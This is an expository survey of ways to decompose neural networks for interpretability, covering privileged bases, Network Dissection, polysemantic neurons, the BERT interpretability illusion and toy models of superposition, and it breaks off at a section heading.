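# Beyond neurons, attention heads and filters: distributed and coarse-grained ways to decompose neural networks

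## What it means to break a neural network into parts

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network does a task well, such as labelling photographs or predicting the next word of a text. Nobody chooses the steps the network takes between input and output. In the 1980s, Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that the units between input and output have no target values during training, so the learning procedure determines what they compute.

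Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps. They often compare their work to reverse engineering a compiled program, a comparison Olah develops in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A network has far too many possible inputs for anyone to learn its behaviour by trying them one at a time. A programmer has the same problem with an unfamiliar program and solves it by reading the code, which is finite. But to understand the code, the programmer must split the machine's memory into variables and work out what each one represents. Similarly, researchers must find a *decomposition* of the network, a division into parts that they can study separately and then put back together.

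A network's design already divides it into *architectural units*: neurons, convolutional filters, attention heads and layers. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025), these units often don't match the functions the network performs, so researchers have looked for more abstract or more distributed ways to divide it.

### The units that the architecture supplies

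A *neuron* takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function g:

a = g(w · x + b)

A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron with weights (2, −1) and no constant outputs 5 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the input (1, 3). The output a is called the neuron's activation.

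Networks that process images use *convolutional filters*, small grids of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. On a colour image, a filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights, one for each of the three colour values in each of the nine pixels it covers. At each position, the filter computes a weighted sum of those values, much as a neuron does. The sums form a new image, with high values wherever the patch resembled the pattern in the weights. Because the weights are the same at every position, researchers usually count the whole filter as one unit.

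A *layer* is a group of units that process the same input in parallel and pass their activations on together. A network has few layers, so testing them all takes little compute, but each one does a lot of computation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units on which researchers run causal experiments, and it treats layers as a place to start a search rather than as an explanation.

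Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the *residual stream*. It starts as a vector that depends only on the token. Each layer then takes a linear projection of the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back to the stream. At any depth, the stream is only the sum of the starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

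The layers of a transformer alternate between two types. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of neurons like those above and treats each token's vector separately. An attention layer moves information from one token to another, and consists of *attention heads*. For the token at position i, a head compares a vector derived from x_i (the query) with a vector derived from each token x_j up to that point (the key), and converts the match scores into weights A_ij that add up to one. The rest takes three lines:

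v_j = W_V x_j

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

h_i = W_O r_i

The head computes a value vector from each token, averages these vectors using the attention weights, then projects the average and adds it to the stream at position i. For instance, a head might attend from a pronoun to the name it refers to and copy information about the name to the pronoun's position.

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results r of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look interdependent. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block W_O per head and showed that the layer's output is the sum of W_O r over the heads. The heads therefore divide the layer's arithmetic exactly, but they may not each have a separate function, since one head could do several jobs and several heads could share one.

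The residual stream is also crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a model with 50 such layers, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1, and all of them pass information through it.

### Activation space and changes of basis

A layer of n neurons produces n numbers for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in an n-dimensional space, the *activation space*, with one axis for each neuron. A *direction* is a vector in this space, usually of length one, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis. Other directions mix neurons, for example 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

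A *basis* is a set of axes just large enough to give every point its coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates and leaves the points where they are. Suppose that the next layer multiplies the activation a by a matrix W. If R is a rotation, then

(W Rᵀ)(R a) = W a

because Rᵀ undoes R. One can therefore rotate the activations, make the opposite change to the weights that use them, and get the same output from different internal numbers.

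Allowing any direction to count as a part makes the search for parts harder. A researcher can test every neuron, and in principle all 2ⁿ subsets of n neurons, but the number of directions is infinite. Mueller and colleagues add that the coefficients that define a direction are not part of the original network. Researchers have to find them with an extra tool, such as a trained classifier, which can introduce its own errors.

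### Local and distributed codes

The reason for looking beyond single neurons is older than modern deep learning. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways for a network to represent a set of things. In a *local* code, each thing has its own unit. In a *distributed* code, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

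In "Distributed Representations", Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart granted that local codes are easier to understand, but argued that distributed codes generalise without extra machinery. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from all the units active in the chimpanzee pattern change. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network also becomes more likely to conclude that gorillas like onions. Hinton had simulated a simple version of this in 1981. The three expected networks to have separate modules for very different kinds of content, with distributed codes inside each module, a design they called "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Smolensky discussed the relation between units and concepts in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", another chapter of the same collection, *Parallel Distributed Processing*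 (1986).

Two neurons are enough to show how such a code works. Let f1 be the redness of an object and f2 its roundness, and let the activations of the two neurons be

a = ( (f1 + f2)/√2 , (f1 − f2)/√2 )

Both neurons respond to both properties. An object with redness 3 and roundness 1 gives about (2.83, 1.41), while an object with redness 1 and roundness 3 gives (2.83, −1.41), so the first neuron alone cannot tell them apart. Now project the activation onto the direction (1, 1)/√2:

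(f1 + f2)/2 + (f1 − f2)/2 = f1

The projection returns redness exactly, and projecting onto (1, −1)/√2 does the same for roundness. The code is distributed over the neurons, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes it local. Olah uses "distributed" in this sense, for codes that give independent properties different directions, whether or not those directions coincide with neurons.

The recovery is exact because the two properties have directions at right angles to each other. A layer that represents more properties than it has neurons must let the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Projecting onto one property's direction then also picks up a little of the other properties.

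### Privileged bases

Although a rotation can undo the mixing, neurons are still a special set of axes in most layers, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, the object with redness 1 and roundness 3 has activation (2.83, −1.41), which a ReLU turns into (2.83, 0). Projecting this onto the redness and roundness directions gives redness 2 and roundness 2. A ReLU applied directly to redness and roundness would have left both values unchanged, since both are positive. Because the nonlinearity's effect depends on the basis, one can no longer rotate the activations and compensate in the weights.

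If the architecture treats some axes differently from rotated ones, those axes form a *privileged basis*. Olah compares this to a processor whose instructions work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to store one thing per byte. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align properties with neurons, but does not guarantee it. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

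Nothing comparable acts on the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, so one can rotate the stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing what the model does. In theory, then, the stream's coordinates should be arbitrary.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They found that between 20 and 60 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. They also measured kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Randomly oriented directions should give a kurtosis of 3, but the model's activations had a much higher value. After a random rotation, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were tied to the original axes.

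The researchers also trained transformers with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well without this alignment, and the kurtosis of their stream stayed near 3. Further experiments ruled out the normalisation step as the cause of the alignment and made numerical rounding an unlikely one. The researchers tentatively attributed it to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. Extreme values on certain axes show that training favoured those axes, but they are weak evidence that any single axis stands for something a person could name.

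### Functional roles and how to test them

The *functional role* of a part is what it contributes to the network's behaviour, and the evidence for that role is what changes when somebody alters the part. Williams and colleagues borrow this point from the philosophy of neuroscience, where writers have long argued that a component's role depends on its effects in the larger system. Looking inside the network is not enough to establish a part's role, because a classifier trained on a layer's activations may detect, say, the grammatical number of a noun even though no later layer uses that information.

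The simplest causal test is *ablation*, in which the researcher sets a part's contribution to zero, or replaces it with its average over many inputs, and records how the output changes. The average is often safer because a part's contribution may never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero may disrupt the network because the value is unusual rather than because the contribution is missing.

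*Activation patching* replaces the part's value with the one it takes on a different input. Suppose that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the same sentence about Italy, saves the output of one attention head, and inserts it into the run about France. If the model now leans towards "Rome", the head carried information about which country was in question. Mueller and colleagues express the size of such a change as an indirect effect:

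IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of "Paris", x is the input, z is the part, z₁ is its normal value, and z₂ is the inserted value. The "do" marks a value the experimenter imposed. Ablation uses the same formula, with z₂ set to zero or an average.

Testing every part this way takes a separate run of the network for each, and there are soon too many combinations to test. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, but Mueller and colleagues warn that these estimates are not always accurate. Even actual interventions can mislead, because when researchers ablate one attention head, other heads sometimes compensate, making the ablated head look less important than it was.

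Most behaviours involve several parts, and researchers call a small set of parts and connections that accounts for one behaviour a *circuit*. To test a circuit's *faithfulness*, they ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. A common score is

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

where m(nothing) is the result with every candidate part ablated. If the full network scores 4.0, the circuit alone 3.3 and the fully ablated network 0.5, then F is 0.8. The score covers outputs only. Two systems can agree on every output and reach it by different routes, so a stricter test also changes values inside the circuit and checks that the full network responds in the same way.

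*Completeness* means that the circuit includes everything that takes part in the behaviour. If two heads can each do the same job alone, a circuit with only one of them may be perfectly faithful. But when the researcher ablates that circuit and leaves the rest of the network running, the behaviour continues, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. *Sparsity* measures how little of the network the circuit uses. It matters because the whole network is always a faithful and complete circuit of itself, but explains nothing. Comparisons of sparsity need a common unit, because ten heads make up far more of the network than ten neurons.

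### Decompose, describe, validate

Researchers reverse engineer a neural network in three steps. They decompose it into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and validate the descriptions by testing predictions that follow from them. In practice, they repeat these steps, but they always describe and test parts that have already been chosen.

In the two-neuron code, a poor choice of parts can still pass a validation test. Suppose a researcher treats each neuron as a part and describes the first as a detector of things that are red or round. To test this description, the researcher sets the neuron to zero. For the object with redness 3 and roundness 1, the activation becomes (0, 1.41), and the projections give redness 1 and roundness −1. The network now mishandles both colour and shape, as the researcher expected, even though it has no use for a category of things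 that are red or round. Removing the component along (1, 1)/√2 instead would have reduced redness to 0 and left roundness unchanged at 1.

A failed test might not help either. The researcher might respond by adding exceptions to the description of the neuron, when the mistake was to treat the neuron as a part. For this reason, Olah thinks researchers can understand a network only if they find parts they can understand independently. His analogy is a computer program, which is hard to follow if it is written as one giant function, but far harder if nobody has divided its memory into meaningful variables. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division, and would judge each candidate by how well it helps researchers explain, predict and control the network. On either view, a researcher who has tested only neurons cannot know that a rotated pair of axes would have worked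 better.

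## What single neurons and convolutional filters respond to

The simplest way to guess what a neuron does is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. By 2013, several groups had done this with image networks. The top images for a neuron often shared a shape or an object, and the researchers interpreted the neuron as a detector for that shape or object.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether neurons were any better in this respect than other directions in activation space. They wrote φ(x) for a layer's activations on an image x, and e_i for the axis of neuron i. From a set of images that the network had not trained on, they picked the ones with the largest values of

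⟨φ(x), e_i⟩

The activation of neuron i is the dot product of its layer's activation vector with the basis vector e_i. Szegedy and colleagues picked the images with the largest dot product, then replaced e_i with a random direction v and picked the top images again. They did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as the top images for a neuron did. For example, one neuron in the digit network responded most to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction gave digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than a random basis for studying a layer.

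If they were right, there would be no reason to divide a layer into neurons rather than any other set of directions. But they judged the images by eye, without a score, and looked only at the extreme end of each direction.

### Scoring filters against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured what filters respond to instead of judging it by eye. They assembled a dataset called Broden, whose images are labelled for about 1,200 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, objects and scenes. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept.

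To score a filter, they ran the network on every image and recorded the filter's activation at every position. They chose a threshold that the activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the image, and marked the region M where the activation was above the threshold. They then compared M with the region L that the labels mark for a concept, using the *intersection over union*:

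IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images in the dataset. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 1,000 pixels, and 500 pixels belong to both regions. The union is 1,500 pixels and the IoU is 0.33. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of 1,000 pixels each need to share only 77 pixels to pass it. They report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

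Their main test used an AlexNet trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 filters. They counted how many different concepts had at least one detector among the filters, then applied a random rotation to the 256 activations and counted again. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, and the number of detectors fell in both.

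The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can undo it. To confirm this, Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a scene network on rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without a rotation. But the rotation destroys the match between concepts and axes. A random direction in 256 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√256, or 1/16, along each axis, so every rotated coordinate mixes nearly all the filters.

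People could also make sense of most of the original filters. Zhou and colleagues had raters describe the image patches that activated each filter most, and asked other raters whether the descriptions fitted. These raters accepted descriptions for 194 of the 256 filters in conv5: 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. In the first layer, they accepted descriptions for 57 of the 96 filters, nearly all of them for colours and textures. For the 194 filters in conv5, raters approved 91% of the human labels and 71% of the automatic labels from Broden.

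Both Szegedy's group and Bau's used AlexNet, so their disagreement probably comes from their different measures. For example, Zhou and colleagues examined a rotated direction whose top image patches consistently showed heads, and anyone judging by eye would have called it a head detector. Over the whole dataset, however, it matched the labelled heads less well than the best single filter did. The images that activate a direction most strongly can be similar even if the direction doesn't track any concept across the rest of its range.

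The rotation test has limits. A filter scores badly if it detects something that Broden has no label for. If a filter passes the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the best match, so many filters could have a second, unrelated use even when the count of detectors is high. The test also compares filters only with random directions. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often matches a combination of several filters, and a well-chosen combination might match it better than any single filter does.

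### Ablating filters and rotated directions

IoU measures what a filter responds to, but that response may have little effect on the network's output. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) tested this by setting the weights of one filter at a time to zero. Morcos and colleagues had recently done similar experiments and found that filters selective for one class mattered little for overall accuracy, which led them to doubt that such filters were worth studying.

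Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding about overall accuracy but drew a different conclusion, because they also measured accuracy for each class. When they ablated a filter that responded to beds in the conv5 layer of a scene network, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and by 15% for bedrooms. Ablating a filter that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. The network distinguishes 365 classes, so even a loss of 50 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.14 points. For more than half of the conv5 filters, ablation lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

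Zhou and colleagues also compared filters with random directions. To ablate a random direction, they rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, a newer image network, ablating a filter usually reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than ablating a random direction did. With only 200 test images per class, chance inflates the largest drop among the 365 classes, but it does so for both filters and random directions. Ablating a filter also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that they had to magnify the graph's scale 1,000 times to show it.

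Specialisation also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues randomly switched off half of the conv5 filters at each training step, a technique called dropout, the trained network spread information about each class over more filters. Ablating any one filter harmed the network less, and far fewer filters matched a concept in Broden. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar but weaker effect on ablation.

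### Why the choice of axes matters in some layers

The earlier discussion of privileged bases suggests that neuron axes should matter only where a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made this precise. For a nonlinearity σ, they worked out which invertible matrices A have a matching matrix B such that, for every x,

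σ(A x) = B σ(x)

If such a B exists, one can transform the activations before the nonlinearity and correct for it afterwards. For a ReLU, the only matrices A that qualify are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. Matrices that mix neurons can fail even in two dimensions. For example, a ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0), so any B gives the same result for both. But if A first replaces (x1, x2) with ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2), the ReLU outputs (0, 1.41) and (0, 2.83), and no matrix can turn (1, 0) into both. Without a nonlinearity, every invertible A qualifies.

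Godfrey and colleagues tested the idea by running Network Dissection on three networks. One was ResNet-50, in which each block adds its output to a running total, much as transformer layers do, and then applies a ReLU to the total. The others were a ResNet-50 that they had trained without this final ReLU and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the share of units that counted as detectors fell as they rotated the activations, as it had in AlexNet. In the modified ResNet-50, the share stayed flat, though it rose in a convolutional layer inside the blocks. In ConvNeXt, it rose, so random directions matched more concepts than the neurons did.

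The first two results fit the theory well, since the two ResNets differ in the ReLU and little else. The theory does not explain the rise, which Godfrey and colleagues call surprising. If a layer has no preferred axes, neurons should do about as well as random directions, not worse. The networks without the final ReLU had far fewer detectors in any basis, so the rise starts from a low level. Still, it shows that the neuron axes can be a poor choice even on the measure where they first did better than random directions. Later work has found groups of units that form separate modules only after a rotation.

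### Units with several meanings

Even where filters are easier to interpret than random directions, many respond to more than one thing. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studied this in a network almost identical to AlexNet. The usual way to visualise a neuron was to start from a random image and adjust its pixels to maximise the neuron's activation. For a neuron that responds to several types of image, this often produced a jumble of all of them.

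Nguyen and colleagues therefore sorted the images first. For each output neuron, which stands for one class, they grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of that class into ten clusters according to their activations in a late layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and started the adjustment from that average. For the "grocery store" neuron, the method produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "bell pepper", it produced peppers of different colours, alone and in groups. They applied the same method to neurons inside the network and found several types of image at every layer, with more variety in the higher layers.

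Most of these are varieties of one concept. The grocery store neuron was trained to detect the whole class, so it has to respond to both shopfronts and vegetables. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, and the clustering method returns ten groups whether or not the images fall naturally into ten. The study shows that one picture is a bad summary of what a neuron responds to, but it is weaker evidence that neurons respond to unrelated concepts.

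Some filters are harder to explain in this way. In GoogLeNet, another image network, Zhou and colleagues found in their 2017 study that one filter responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. Horses and dogs look alike in many ways, and a jet's body is roughly a white ellipsoid, so one could argue that each filter detects a single visual pattern for which English has no word. In a similar case from the 2018 ablation experiments, removing a filter that responds to trade signs on a white background harmed the seemingly unrelated classes ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic depends partly on the concepts the researcher has for describing it.

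### Why top-activating examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the same neuron can seem to have a different meaning in each dataset. BERT is a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. It adds a marker to every sentence, and researchers often use the marker's final vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each of this vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron.

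Among questions from Quora, those with the highest values for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. The pattern was clear in each dataset, so a researcher who had used only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

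To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences, without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets (80%) of sentences with the highest activations for a neuron, 27 of the 33 sets (82%) for a random direction, and 4 of the 29 sets (14%) of randomly chosen sentences. A neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

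Neurons did no better than random directions here, as in Szegedy's experiment. Godfrey and colleagues' theory would also predict this, because the neurons tested were coordinates of BERT's hidden state rather than neurons of an MLP layer, so no nonlinearity acts on each one separately. The result is therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons. The warning about top examples applies more widely, because the causes Bolukbasi and colleagues identified have little to do with neurons.

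Random directions in activation space look meaningful partly because similar sentences have similar vectors, so a dataset forms clusters. Suppose a dataset has three clusters, and along some direction recipes have values around 1, sports reports around 2, and questions about songs around 3. The ten highest values will all come from questions about songs, even if the direction has nothing to do with music. Any other direction will also have some cluster at its far end.

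The other main cause is that each dataset covers only part of the activation space. If the songs are missing from a second dataset, a different cluster will be at the far end. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell which dataset a sentence came from, and it easily separated most of the datasets. They add that annotators sometimes make mistakes, though the low rate for random sentences suggests that mistakes explain only a small part of the effect.

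Some directions did carry meaning beyond a single cluster. As the value of neuron 275 rose across the Quora sentences, the word "quick" became steadily rarer. In the sentences from novels, 27% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's value rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages, so many of the trends were specific to one dataset.

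The ten sentences that activate a neuron most are a tiny sample, about 0.006% of the 164,246 sentences in the Quora data. A neuron might respond weakly but reliably to something that never appears in those ten, and later layers may depend on the weaker responses. Testing on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, catches some of these mistakes, and looking at the whole range of activations catches others.

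### Shared words and measures of polysemanticity

To count polysemantic neurons, a researcher needs a rule for when two inputs are unrelated. A rule based on meaning can misclassify neurons that respond to a word with several meanings. If a neuron is active for "bank" in both a sentence about loans and a sentence about a river, standard measures treat it as responding to two unrelated concepts. The neuron may simply respond to the word "bank", but researchers often interpret this result as a sign of superposition.

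Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They chose 407 ambiguous nouns and verbs from a collection of texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word. They built pairs of sentences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither, and measured how similar the activations of the MLP neurons were at the word in question. In all nine language models they tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two different senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. They summarise the gap as

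R = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

where M is the average similarity and the subscript names what the two sentences share. If the effects of word and meaning simply add up, as their checks suggest, call them W and S. The formula then becomes (W − S)/(W + S), so R is 0 when both contribute equally and 1 when only the word matters. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, M_word was 0.117, M_meaning was 0.076 and R was 0.45. On this reading, the word accounts for a little over 70% of the combined effect.

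Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than carry the word's identity forward from the input, but their evidence is modest. The vectors that represent words before the first layer already give R values between 0.71 and 0.89. R was higher in the first MLP layer in six of the eight models, though in GPT-2 it rose only from 0.713 to 0.735. In the other two, BERT and a similar model, it was lower. In GPT-2, R then fell to 0.29 by the last layer. A model that starts with the word and gradually works out its meaning from context would show much the same pattern.

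In GPT-2, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer distinguished strongly between two senses of a word. Ablating these neurons reduced the model's accuracy at telling the senses apart by 8 percentage points, from 73%, while ablating neurons that responded equally to both senses reduced it by less than one point. The neurons that respond equally therefore contribute little to distinguishing the senses, although the model may need them for other purposes. Learned directions can also fail to separate senses. Among the latents of sparse autoencoders (small networks trained to find such directions) that were active for an ambiguous word, between 18% and 36% did not distinguish its senses.

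It is less clear how much the problem inflates counts of polysemantic neurons. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard scores to their own sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word. They tested only ambiguous words selected for the purpose, and they warn against treating the figure as a general rate. They also devised a correction that lowers a neuron's score if it responds consistently to one word. In GPT-2, this removed the label "polysemantic" from only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and from 10.4% on average across layers. The correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, so the true share of mislabeled neurons may be higher.

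## How a layer can hold more features than it has neurons

Ambiguous words accounted for only a few of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, so the rest need another explanation. The best-known one is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

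### Features as directions

Superposition presupposes that features correspond to directions in activation space. According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a layer's activation on an input x is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

a(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) w_j

Here w_j is the direction of feature j, and f_j(x) measures how strongly the feature is present. The feature can be a complicated function of the input, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The two-neuron code for redness and roundness has this form.

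The weak form of the hypothesis is that some features have directions, and the strong form is that all of them do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports counterexamples to the strong form, including quantities that vary along a curve rather than a line. Superposition requires only the weak form, since only the features in superposition need to have directions.

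In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give two reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. One is the well-known result that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The other is that every layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if the feature has a direction. Features represented in other ways would take more layers to detect. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this makes other representations inefficient, but call this an intuition.

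A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. But if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03. These overlaps cause small false readings, called *interference*.

### A toy model

To find out whether training produces such codes, Elhage and colleagues needed a network whose true features they knew, so they made up the data. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

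h = W x

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, and the network uses the same directions to store the features and to read them. The entries of WᵀW are the dot products between directions, and b is a list of constants, or biases. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − output_i)²

where I_i is the *importance* of feature i. It stands in for the fact that some features help a real network more than others.

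In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important features in directions at right angles to each other and did not represent the other 15. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them. The less important ones shared dimensions first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, while the most important still had a dimension each. At high sparsity, all the represented features shared dimensions. A network without the final ReLU represented only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

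The loss explains the difference. Without the ReLU, it behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first term falls when the network represents a feature, and the second rises when directions overlap. In this linear network, overlap always raises the second term by at least as much as representing an extra feature lowers the first. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no loss as long as only one feature is active, because the ReLU turns the negative reading into zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too.

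Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores h = f1 − f2 and reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network recovers neither. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network stored only f1 and always output zero for f2, the error would be p. Sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without.

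Without a ReLU, the best linear readout of h recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A layer may therefore contain a feature even if a linear classifier detects it poorly.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature received:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

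where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, and each member of an opposite pair has D = 1/2. The values clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues think this neat geometry is probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Superposition also need not include every feature. In a version of the model with equal importances, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out.

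### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon arrangement, five unit vectors lie in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.309, and non-neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.809. The sum of the squared dot products between different vectors is as small as it can be for five unit vectors in a plane.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five readings are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. A bias of −0.309 brings the false readings for the two neighbours to 0, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0. The bias also lowers the reading for feature 1 to 0.691.

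The outcome changes when two features are active:

| Active features, each with value 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, features 1 and 3 each lower the other's reading from 1 to 0.191, and the bias removes what is left, so both read zero. Feature 2 is inactive, but it lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so it reads 0.309 after the bias. If all five features are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no method of reading can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

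Trained networks compensate for the bias by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.447, a single feature with value 1 comes out as exactly 1. Weaker values still come out too low, so a feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

These errors are tolerable only if features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Then two or more are active on about 2% of inputs. A network that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the other three would miss at least one active feature on 14% of inputs. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would be active on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would represent most of those incorrectly.

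Elhage and colleagues also found that a feature's direction depended on which other features it occurred with. Features that always occurred together received directions at right angles where there was room, and neighbouring directions where there was not. Features that never occurred together received opposite directions, which cancel only when both features are present.

### Storing features and computing with them

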